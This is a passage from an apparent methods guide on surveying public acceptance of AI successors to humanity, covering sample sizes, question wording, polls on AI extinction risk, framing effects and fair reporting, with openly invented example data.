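The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a small effect of *d* = 0.2, this gives about 392 people per group, or 784 in total. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so *d* = 0.1 requires 1,568 per group.

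Differences between pictures raise the number of people needed. If the standard deviation between pictures is 0.2, detecting *d* = 0.2 takes about 650 people per type with forty pictures of each type, and about 1,800 with twenty. With fifteen or fewer, no number of people is enough, because the uncertainty from the pictures alone is too large.

Detecting the eliminated effect takes more participants, because it is a difference between two differences and all four averages contribute uncertainty. In a two-by-two design that varies whether the successors are robots or software and whether feeling is mentioned, each of the four groups needs about 784 people to detect an eliminated effect of 0.2. That is 3,136 people in total, four times as many as for a simple depiction effect of the same size. Differences in how likeable the pictures are cancel out if the same pictures appear with and without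 the sentence about feeling.

The full design has three forms, which makes six combinations of form and feeling. It needs about 4,700 people, or 392 for each of the twelve versions. The eliminated effect in the invented results was 0.3 points, or *d* ≈ 0.19 with the standard deviation of 1.6 used earlier for this scale, so 4,700 people would be barely enough. Detecting an eliminated effect of *d* = 0.1 would require almost 19,000.

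Most teams can't afford that. A team with money for about 1,300 participants should probably use only the peaceful ending, state in every version that the AIs can feel, and compare humanoid robots with software in forty scenes each. The team won't learn how much a body leads people to assume an AI can feel when the scene doesn't say so, but it will have a reasonable chance of detecting a small depiction effect.

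## Wording the question and choosing respondents

A figure such as "a third of the public would accept AI successors" depends on which answers people could choose from and who responded, as well as on how the successors were depicted. It can therefore mislead even when a survey matches scenes with robots to scenes with software. Random assignment protects the comparison between depictions reasonably well, because both groups choose from the same answers. It does not correct the overall level of acceptance, which is the figure newspapers are most likely to report.

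### One public, five results

Suppose 100 people read the same vignette. Sixteen welcome the AI successors. Another 20 think the end of humanity is a loss but wouldn't condemn anyone for agreeing to it. Forty condemn it, and 24 have no view. If the people without a view have to choose between two options, half of them pick each one. If they have to agree or disagree with a statement, 18 of the 24 agree, whatever it is. These invented people would produce the following results:

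| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| "Is this good or bad?" | 28% good, 72% bad |
| "Is this acceptable or unacceptable?" | 48% acceptable, 52% unacceptable |
| The same, with "don't know" as an option | 36% acceptable, 40% unacceptable, 24% don't know |
| "This is acceptable." Agree or disagree? | 54% agree, 46% disagree |
| "This is unacceptable." Agree or disagree? | 58% agree, 42% disagree |

So a majority agrees that replacement is acceptable, and a majority also agrees that it is unacceptable.

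The first two results differ because people can accept things they regret, such as the closure of a village school with three pupils left. Calling something "acceptable" is also a judgment about somebody's action. If a natural virus wiped out humanity, there would be no decision to accept or reject, and respondents would have to guess what the question was about. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a future is "good or bad" and to keep "acceptable or unacceptable" for people's decision to hand over to AI.

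Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement *acquiescence*. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Acquiescence may have somewhat inflated the share of AIMS respondents who agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Naming both sides in the question, such as by asking whether extinction is likely or unlikely, avoids most of the problem.

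Surveys need separate answer options for "neither good nor bad" and "don't know". A respondent may judge that a happy civilisation of machines would balance the loss of humanity, which is different from having no view. Fewer people called extinction bad in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, which offered "neither", than in the one by Schubert and colleagues, which didn't. The samples differed too, but some people who answered "bad" in the survey without a middle option would probably have chosen "neither" if it had been offered.

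A large "don't know" group can matter more than the gap between the two sides. In a September 2026 poll for *Politico*, 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). If the pollster had made everyone choose, support for a pause could have been anywhere from 48 to 70 per cent.

The number of answer options on the scale may also affect the results. In early 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 46 per cent expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans a similar question that April but let them choose between several degrees of good and harm. Only 19 per cent chose the middle option, while 48 per cent expected more good than harm, compared with 9 per cent in the Monmouth poll.

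The finer scale can't fully explain a gap this large. Rethink Priorities points out that Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. That would be a depiction effect, but respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two descriptions, and the polls were a few months apart.

### What comes before the question, and beside it

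Respondents who have just answered ten questions about killer robots will probably judge AI successors more harshly than those who have just answered ten about medical research. Researchers should therefore ask for the replacement judgment before any questions about risk, and preferably before any other questions about AI. If they can't, they can randomise the order and check whether it changes the answers.

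*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of AI researchers, illustrates how much answers might depend on earlier questions. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast put the chance at 50 per cent by 2047. Others answered the same question about every *occupation*, after first giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

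An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a 69-year gap between the forecasts for the two is strange. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. Thinking about particular jobs first may have made full automation seem further off, but the questions also differed in some of their instructions and in whether they asked about tasks or occupations.

The options listed together in a question can also affect answers. The same survey asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among outcomes of advanced AI that ranged from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9 per cent to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Some of them also estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in a separate question, and their average was 16.2 per cent. The second figure should have been lower, because extinction was meant to be one example of an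 extremely bad outcome. Perhaps people give an outcome a higher probability when they don't have to divide 100 per cent between it and other outcomes.

A survey about AI successors can show each respondent one depiction or several side by side. Someone who sees only robots judges them against whatever alternative she has in mind. Someone who sees robots next to software notices the robots' bodies and may think the researcher wants her to care about them. The two formats also measure different things. Seventy per cent of people could prefer robots to software as successors even if they all found both unacceptable.

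A questionnaire can include both formats if the single depiction comes first. The researcher then measures the depiction effect from the first answers and treats the side-by-side answers as preferences.

### Three American polls on human survival

Three polls from 2026 seem to disagree widely about how Americans see the danger from AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27 per cent thought extinction because of AI was likely. In a *Politico* poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, according to the sum of three figures listed in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned.

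| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to "go extinct because of AI" | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, by Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
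| Quinnipiac University | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

The subjects in the table follow the published summaries, and the questionnaires may phrase them a little differently.

Much of the disagreement comes from which answers each headline counts. *Politico*'s figure would have been 37 per cent if it had counted only "almost certain" and "significant", and Quinnipiac University's would have been 38 per cent if it had counted only the very concerned. The similarity may be a coincidence, because a person can be very concerned about a risk she considers small.

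The polls also don't establish that fear of extinction rose from 27 to 73 per cent over the summer, because the questions changed along with the dates, and registered voters are not the same population as adults. The two September polls did follow warnings about rogue AI agents and calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development, which may have worried people. The margins of error, 2.2 points for the *Politico* poll and 3.5 for Quinnipiac's, cover only chance variation in who was recruited, not the effects of different dates, questions or populations.

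News reports make the answers sound more alike than they were. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes *Politico*'s summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". This wording fairly describes someone who sees a moderate risk, but readers could easily take it as a prediction.

None of the three polls asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. They measured expectation or worry, which don't reliably show whether someone would accept replacement. Richard Sutton expects that AI could displace humans and thinks people shouldn't resist, while a respondent who considers AI harmless may still find the idea of AI successors repulsive. The disaster that respondents feared may also have involved no successor, as it would if terrorists used an AI-designed virus to kill everyone. When Quinnipiac asked respondents what concerned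 them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

### Random assignment of the question itself

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of AI researchers, avoided most of these problems by giving different wordings to random groups within one survey. In autumn 2023, each respondent estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from one of three causes:

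| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could end humanity, so the probability for loss of control can't logically be the higher one. Yet its mean was 3.2 points higher. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, which makes the standard error of the difference

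$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321} + \frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 1.2$$

The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey's 2022 round, with about 150 people per question, also found a higher mean for loss of control (20.5 against 15.7 per cent). Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The effect is small (*d* of about 0.13), and the 100-year limit made even less difference.

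Changing the form of an answer can affect results more than changing the cause. Half the researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the others gave the probability of this happening by fixed years. The combined forecast was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen example odds of other unlikely events. But adding an example to the definition of AI safety research made practically no difference (*d* = −0.03), so a designer needn't test every minor change in wording.

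A newer edition of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, broadly agrees with the 2023 figures. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a mean of 18.3 per cent and a median of 10 for the general question. All three versions together had a mean of 18.2 per cent among 1,489 respondents, so the other two must have averaged about 18 per cent. The loss-of-control version may still have attracted higher estimates, because lower ones for the 100-year version could have offset them.

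The median for the general question doubled while its mean rose by only two points. Many people answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of respondents say 10 or more. In the new edition, 51 per cent of respondents across the three versions answered 10 or more. A reader who saw only the medians would think researchers had become twice as worried.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes misunderstandings of the survey's methods partly to the brief write-up of the 2022 round. A team that tests several wordings should publish each one in full, with the number of people who saw it.

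### Opinions formed on the spot

People usually answer an interviewer's question even if they have never thought about it. A *pseudo-opinion* is an answer that someone makes up on the spot and that reflects no settled view. Pseudo-opinions are an obvious concern in surveys about AI successors. Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI among their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Many of that 25 per cent may have had no firm belief about extinction until they were asked, which is at least as plausible as the headline's interpretation that they were indifferent.

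In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities reworded several questions from an earlier YouGov poll, partly to see whether the answers would stay the same. YouGov had set no time limit, and 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 9 per cent thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. The time limits account for some of the gap. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, and its figures of 9 and 22 per cent exclude people who chose it.

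YouGov had also asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" could refer to how likely extinction seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious the respondent feels. The same objection applies to Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry separately, and 72 per cent of its respondents worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. It called its results preliminary and warned that such questions may elicit pseudo-opinions.

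The simplest check is to ask the same people again two weeks later. Suppose a share *s* of respondents have a settled view and repeat it, while the rest toss a mental coin each time. The share *A* who give the same answer twice is then

$$A = s + \frac{1 - s}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 2A - 1$$

If 80 per cent of respondents repeat their answer when asked again, and those without a settled view pick between two answers at random, only 60 per cent have a settled view, because half of the other 40 per cent repeat their answer by chance. This estimate is too high if people remember what they said the first time, and too low if some of them changed their minds.

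Counterarguments can also help show whether respondents had good reasons for their answers. After respondents have judged replacement, a random third read a serious argument against their answer, another third read a feeble one ("many people would disagree with you"), and the rest read nothing. It is sensible to change one's mind in response to a good argument, but if the feeble argument moves as many people as the serious one, they probably had little reason for their original answers.

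Knowledge questions can show whether respondents know what current AI systems do, or whether they understand that extinction means nobody is left. They don't show whether respondents have a view on successors, since someone can know all this without having one, and a person who has never used a chatbot may firmly believe that the Earth belongs to humans. A better test is to ask about a policy that doesn't exist, such as an invented treaty on AI succession. Anybody who supports or opposes it is willing to give an opinion formed on the spot. The researcher should tell respondents afterwards that the policy was made up.

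In deliberation, the slowest method, a random sample of people read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. The researcher then compares their answers with those of a similar group that did none of this. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) includes such methods in its review of research on public attitudes. The results show what people might think after a weekend of study and discussion, which may be more useful to a government than their first reaction. They don't show what the public thinks now, and the choice of experts or briefings can introduce its own depiction of AI successors.

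Respondents may also hide opinions they do have. Saying that one would be fine with the end of humanity may feel embarrassing, for example. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 per cent, twice the 9 per cent who said so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fears, but they may equally have overestimated other people's.

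### Who answers

Random assignment can show that a depiction affects judgments even in an unusual sample, such as science fiction fans. However, the level of acceptance of replacement in that sample applies only to similar people.

Many studies recruit through online panels, whose members are paid to answer surveys. Rethink Priorities used one called Prolific and corrected for its make-up with *multilevel regression and poststratification*. This method uses a statistical model to estimate the answers of each type of person, such as older women without a degree, then weights each type by its share of the population. It can't correct for traits that panel members of every type share, such as spending a lot of time online. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis warn that Prolific data may misestimate some attitudes to AI.

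Self-selected samples can be much less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares its Harvard audience with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the researchers. People who expect a catastrophe have more reason to attend a talk about one. The audience was also surveyed more than two years later, with a question that added a remark about "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges instead of a blank box. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 scenario survey also had self-selected respondents. An audience at a symposium on worthy successors might be just as unrepresentative in the other direction.

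Experts are hard to sample too. In 2023, 15 per cent of the AI researchers AI Impacts contacted answered its survey, and about 10 per cent answered the next one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but within each group, people with strong views on extinction could still have been more likely to answer. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

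When a survey covers several countries, it is safer to compare the effects of depiction than overall levels of acceptance. According to Dreksler, Law and colleagues, people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. A higher acceptance rate for AI successors in China might reflect that difference, or it might arise because the translator chose a word closer to "tolerable" than to "acceptable". If the Chinese wording raises every rating by half a point, the difference between the ratings of robots and software stays the same.

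### A model questionnaire page

Respondents see this page right after reading one version of the vignette with the peaceful ending and completing a short comprehension check. They have answered no other questions about AI.

> People have different views on these questions. Please answer about the story you have just read.
>
> 1. Is this future, from the end of humanity onwards, good or bad? *(extremely good, moderately good, slightly good, neither good nor bad, slightly bad, moderately bad, extremely bad; no opinion)*
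> 2. Is it better or worse that AI systems took humanity's place than if nobody had? *(much better, somewhat better, no difference, somewhat worse, much worse; no opinion)*
> 3. Was it acceptable or unacceptable for people to agree that AI systems should carry on after them? *(completely acceptable, mostly acceptable, mostly unacceptable, completely unacceptable; no opinion)*
> 4. What is the main reason for your answer to question 1? *(a few words)*
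> 5. How easily could you imagine changing your answer to question 1? *(very easily, fairly easily, not very easily, not at all)*
> 6. Leaving the story aside, how likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within the next 50 years? *(0 to 100 per cent; no opinion)*

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| The opening sentence mentions different views | Respondents who would accept the end of humanity may otherwise be too embarrassed to admit it. |
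| Questions 1 to 3 name both sides | People who tend to agree with statements have nothing to agree with. |
| A random half of respondents see the options from bad to good | Some people pick the first option that seems reasonable. |
| Question 2 names the alternative | Otherwise respondents would choose their own comparison. |
| Question 3 concerns an agreement | "Acceptable" needs a decision to apply to. |
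| Question 3 has no middle option | People who find the agreement only just acceptable can choose "mostly acceptable", and those without a view have their own box. |
| Question 4 comes after the judgments | Having to give reasons first could change the answers. |
| Question 5 asks about changing one's mind | It is a cheap substitute for a second interview, though people may misjudge how firm their views are. |
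| Question 6 is separate and comes last | It keeps expectation apart from acceptance, and its mention of AI as a killer can't affect the earlier answers. The story may affect this one, so it isn't comparable with national polls. |

The published percentages should include everyone who chose "don't know" in the denominator. In the invented public of 100 people, 36 per cent found replacement acceptable when "don't know" was an option. Leaving out the 24 people who chose it would raise that figure to 47 per cent.

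## Interpreting judgments that change with the depiction

Suppose an experiment finds that 30 per cent of people asked about humanoid robots accept them as humanity's successors, but only 15 per cent of people asked about software accept it. We need to know why the two groups answered differently before we can interpret the gap. An enthusiast for AI succession might conclude that the public will accept it once the machines look human, while a sceptic might conclude that people have no real views on the matter and are only reacting to the depiction.

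The simplest explanation is that the two versions stated different facts. If the robots tend gardens and the software manages the electricity supply, respondents may prefer the robots only because they like gardens. Anyone who reads both texts can spot such a difference, and the researcher can remove it by rewriting them.

Respondents may also have inferred different facts from texts that were identical except for the successor's form. They may have assumed that the robots could feel and the software couldn't. Placebo questions can reveal such assumptions, which can't be found by reading the texts alone.

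Finally, respondents may have believed the same things about the robots and the software, apart from their form, and still judged them differently. Someone may think both would be equally happy, kind and clever, but prefer the robots because something with a human shape would remain on Earth.

All three can contribute to a single gap. Only the last means that the body itself mattered to people.

### Two possible outcomes

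Here are invented results from an experiment that varies the successor's form and whether respondents read a sentence about its mind. For each form, half the respondents read that "they can feel pleasure and pain, though less richly than humans do", and the other half read nothing about minds. Each of the six versions has 400 readers, spread over many scenes. The last two columns show two possible outcomes of the experiment.

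| Successor | Accept, minds not mentioned | Accept, same minds stated: gap shrinks | Accept, same minds stated: gap persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| Software without a body | 15% | 21% | 16% |
| "Advanced AI" | 20% | 22% | 21% |

If the gap between robots and software shrinks from 15 points to 3, assumptions about minds probably produced most of the gap. The sentence seems to have raised people's opinion of the software's mind and lowered their opinion of the robots' minds, which some readers had presumably imagined as rich as their own. A campaigner who wanted the public to accept AI successors would then do better to argue about whether machines have feelings than to make the successors look more appealing. An interaction between form and feeling could also have shrunk the gap, so the researcher still needs the separate background questions.

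If the gap stays at 14 points, people may care about the body itself, but they may also have disbelieved the sentence, especially when it was about software. Or they may have made other assumptions that the sentence didn't address, for example that robots would keep up human customs and software wouldn't.

An experiment on racial discrimination shows that such assumptions can easily persist even when a survey adds information meant to rule them out. Dafoe and colleagues repeated and extended a study in which Americans decided how much to support a welfare applicant called either Emily or Latoya. Some versions also rated the applicant's quality as a worker. The original study had included this rating so that any remaining preference for Emily would reflect racial hostility rather than assumptions about who works hard. The rating made respondents' beliefs about the two women's work histories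 and criminal records more similar. But respondents still made different guesses about whether each woman had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child, so a remaining preference for Emily could reflect those guesses as well as hostility.

### What sampling error allows

The percentages would vary somewhat if the researcher repeated the experiment with new people. For a gap between two versions with *n* readers each, the standard error is

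$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who accept the successor. The interval that runs 1.96 standard errors either way is the usual 95 per cent confidence interval. To find the standard error for the reduction in the gap, the researcher squares the standard errors of the two gaps, adds them and takes the square root.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
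|---|---|---|
| Gap, minds not mentioned | 15 points | 9 to 21 |
| Gap that shrinks | 3 points | −3 to 9 |
| Reduction in that gap | 12 points | 4 to 20 |
| Gap that persists | 14 points | 8 to 20 |
| Reduction in that gap | 1 point | −7 to 9 |

The original gap and the 12-point reduction are both clearly more than chance. The remaining 3 points could reflect a real preference for robots, a slight preference for software, or no preference, so we can't conclude that the body makes no difference once people know about the successors' minds.

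The persistent gap is just as easy to overinterpret. The interval for the reduction in this gap extends to 9 points, so assumptions about minds could still account for more than half of the original 15-point gap. A true reduction of 7 points would be compatible with both outcomes, although they look like opposite findings. With 1,600 readers per version, the intervals would be about 8 to 16 points and −3 to 5 points, and would no longer overlap.

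The abstract version has the same problem on a smaller scale. When the text doesn't mention minds, "advanced AI" scores 5 points higher than software, but the interval runs from just below zero to 10, so a researcher can't tell from this whether people accept the abstract successor more readily.

### Do framing effects discredit moral judgments?

In the best-known experiment on wording, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain programme when told that it would save 200 people, but 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same result. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*.

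In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) used such effects to argue against *moral intuitionism*, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. If someone would call an act right under one wording and wrong under another, and the difference in wording doesn't matter morally, at least one of her judgments must be wrong. If this happens often enough, her way of forming moral judgments is unreliable. If she ought to know this, she shouldn't trust her intuitions without independent support. Any one of her judgments may still be true, but feeling that it is obviously true isn't enough to justify it.

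Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that unreliable intuitions need support but doubts that framing effects are large enough to make them unreliable. She discusses an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man sells a car and lies about a defect. When respondents read about a lie to a stranger before a lie to a friend, 88 per cent thought lying to the friend was worse. When the order was reversed, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton treats the 22-point difference as the chance that the order determined someone's answer, so 78 per cent would have given the same answer either way. Across the significant effects she reviewed, the share whose answers would have stayed the same ranged from 60 to 96 per cent and averaged 80. She is inclined to think that 80 per cent is enough for a judgment to deserve some initial trust.

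By her method, 85 per cent of respondents in the invented experiment would give the same answer about robots and software, because the gap is 15 points. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely it is that the frame determined a particular person's judgment. One reason is that people who change their minds in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone who accepts software also accepts robots, only 15 per cent of people would answer differently. If nobody accepts both, because the 30 per cent who accept robots find software soulless and the 15 per cent who accept software find robots creepy, 45 per cent would answer differently. The group results are compatible with any figure from 15 to 45 per cent, so Demaree-Cotton's 85 per cent is the largest share of people who could give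 the same answer.

McDonald and colleagues also pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options in terms of either gains or losses. The average framing effect was *d* = 0.50 in studies that showed each version to a different group, or 0.22 after a correction for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished. The invented gap of 15 points corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, more than twice the corrected average. However, these experiments didn't vary pictures or descriptions of AIs, and replacing a robot with a program changes more than the wording.

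Demaree-Cotton gives another reason for optimism that applies less well to AI successors. She expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions on which people have strong opinions than for the strange dilemmas psychologists often use, and the end of humanity in the year 2500 is a very strange dilemma. Asking experts instead wouldn't obviously help, because even a high level of academic expertise on the issues didn't seem to reduce the effects of framing or order on philosophers' judgments (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015).

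McDonald and colleagues point out that how much unreliability is tolerable also depends on the stakes. A judgment that would stay the same four times out of five when the question is reframed may be good enough for choosing a charity, but few people would want to rely on it when deciding whether to hand over the planet to AI.

### When the difference isn't an error

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument works only if the versions are morally equivalent, and versions that state different facts about the successors are not. If respondents infer different facts, some may have guessed wrongly, but their moral judgments may still be sensible given what they believed. Only respondents who believe the same things about both successors and still judge them differently could be making the kind of mistake he has in mind, and only if the successor's form doesn't matter morally.

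Philosophers have had the same dispute about a smaller change of wording. In one experiment, 65 per cent of respondents thought it permissible for themselves to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but 90 per cent thought it permissible for "John" to do so. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008) presents such differences as further support for Sinnott-Armstrong. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because respondents know a lot about their own motives and abilities and how an act would affect them, but know none of this about John. These things could matter morally, so the "you" and "John" cases may not be equivalent.

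A respondent who prefers humanoid successors could similarly argue that human form suggests continuity, because people who gave their successors faces and hands probably also passed on music, jokes and table manners. This inference about the successors' culture could be wrong. If a public lottery, rather than people's preferences, had decided the AIs' form, she would lose most of her reason for it.

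She might instead say that human form is part of what she wants to continue, much as some people want a family house to stay standing even if strangers will live in it. More information about the AIs couldn't correct this preference, because it doesn't rest on a belief about them. A survey can't settle whether the preference is shallow, because that depends on what is worth preserving.

A researcher can at least find out whether respondents would defend the difference. After judging one successor, respondents can read the other version and answer, "Should it matter for your judgment whether the AIs have human-like bodies?" If most of those who prefer robots say yes and mention continuity, it would be unfair to treat their preference as a mere bias. If most say no, they are rejecting a distinction they seem to have made. Some may say yes just to appear consistent.

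### Opinions that the question helps to create

Pseudo-opinions may be common. Many psychologists think people often construct a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. If so, there may be no true acceptance rate underlying the 30 and 15 per cent figures.

*Moral preference reversals* reports results that fit this account. In six studies with 719 participants, people judged cases in which someone kills one person to save others. When they saw one case at a time, they rated killing someone directly to save many people as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few, but when they saw both cases together, they rated the direct killing as better. The comparison probably made the number of people saved easier to evaluate. Similarly, a respondent who sees robots and software side by side may notice that they do the same work and stop caring that only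 the robots have bodies. Her later opinion isn't obviously her real one, because the comparison might have brought out what matters to her or merely what is easiest to compare.

But constructed opinions needn't be arbitrary. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts framing with *priming*, in which cues that people barely notice supposedly change their behaviour. Priming research has had major replication failures, while framing effects still look solid. So a strong reaction to a robot's body wouldn't show that any trivial cue, such as the colour of the page, can change people's judgments.

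People also change their answers when the depiction stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the characters' names changed to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers. In the dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, 48 per cent gave a different rating the second time, and 10 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. In another dilemma, the figures were 56 and 20 per cent. Rehren's later *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that reasoned changes of mind couldn't easily explain such instability.

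Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that only studies in which each person sees both frames can properly measure how far framing changes judgments. A study that shows the same people robot successors one week and software successors the next also needs a group that reads the same version twice. If, for example, 22 per cent of people switch sides when robots become software, but 16 per cent switch when the version stays the same, the change in depiction accounts for only about 6 percentage points.

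### Shifts, reversals and stable mistakes

In the invented experiment, acceptance is twice as high for robots as for software, but far below half for both. The depiction changes the level of acceptance without reversing the majority. A reversal would require most people to accept one successor and most to reject the other.

A small shift in opinion can reverse the majority judgment, and a large one can leave it unchanged. If acceptance of replacement rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the majority changes, although the shift is only two percentage points. If it rises from 5 to 45 per cent, the shift is far larger, but most respondents still do not accept replacement. Similarly, a person whose rating moves from 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale still rejects replacement, though much less firmly, while someone who moves from 3 to 5 goes from rejecting it to accepting it. Researchers should therefore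 report the size of the shift as well as any reversal.

A result that holds across every depiction is more useful to a policymaker than one that holds for a single depiction. If 80 per cent of respondents reject replacement by robots, software and "advanced AI" alike, opponents can't dismiss the result as a reaction to an unappealing depiction. But those 80 per cent could still be wrong. People in many societies would have defended slavery however a surveyor had described it, and respondents today could have an equally stable prejudice against machines, or in favour of them.

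The depictions can also share a bias. If they all say that the last humans died peacefully and that the AIs are kind, acceptance may be similarly high for each but misleading about how people would judge a future in which neither is true. McDonald and colleagues make the general point that psychological research can show that a way of forming moral judgments is unreliable, but not that a moral belief is justified.

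### Rewriting a headline

Imagine that a newspaper reports the experiment under the headline "Most people reject AI successors". These are the invented answers from the versions that don't mention minds, including those from people without an opinion:

| Successor | Acceptable | Unacceptable | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| Software without a body | 15% | 74% | 11% |
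| "Advanced AI" | 20% | 52% | 28% |

The headline omits which successors people rejected, although the share who did varies by 22 points depending on the successor. It also slightly overstates the result for "advanced AI". With 400 readers, the interval around 52 per cent runs from 47 to 57, so the researcher can't be confident that a majority of the public would reject that successor. Writing that "almost a third would accept AI successors" would be equally misleading, because that figure comes only from responses about the robots.

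The researcher could have made such headlines less likely by publishing every text, picture and question, the order in which people saw them and the results for each version. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, warn that differences in wording between research teams can undermine comparisons between their studies. If one team publishes only its averages and another gets a different result, the second team can't tell whether opinion has changed or the two surveys described the robot differently.

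The report should also give the range of acceptance across depictions, here 15 to 30 per cent, and the number of versions. The range tends to grow as researchers add versions, even if the depiction makes no difference. If ten versions each had 400 readers and the same true acceptance rate of 20 per cent, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 6 percentage points through chance alone.

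Before collecting any data, the researcher should write down what would count as a reversal. Otherwise it is easy to find one afterwards by leaving out people without an opinion, or by counting a rise in the average from 3.9 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale. A reasonable rule is that more than half of all respondents must accept one successor and more than half must reject another, with both 95 per cent intervals entirely above 50 per cent. With 400 readers per version, this requires about 55 per cent to accept the first and about 55 per cent to reject the second. Similarly, for their 2022 study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong defined their main measure as the share of people who switched sides, and calculated before the analysis that they needed at least 282 participants to estimate a share of 20 per cent with an interval no wider than 10 points.

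By this rule, the invented experiment found no reversal. If the respondents were a representative sample of American adults, a fair headline would be "Most Americans reject humanoid robots or software as humanity's successors". The article could then begin:

In a survey about a future in which humanity dies out peacefully, 58 per cent of Americans said it was unacceptable for people to agree to be succeeded by humanoid robots, and 74 per cent said the same about software. When the survey mentioned only "advanced AI", 52 per cent found this unacceptable, which is too close to half to call a majority, and 28 per cent had no opinion. The survey did not tell these respondents whether the AIs could feel.
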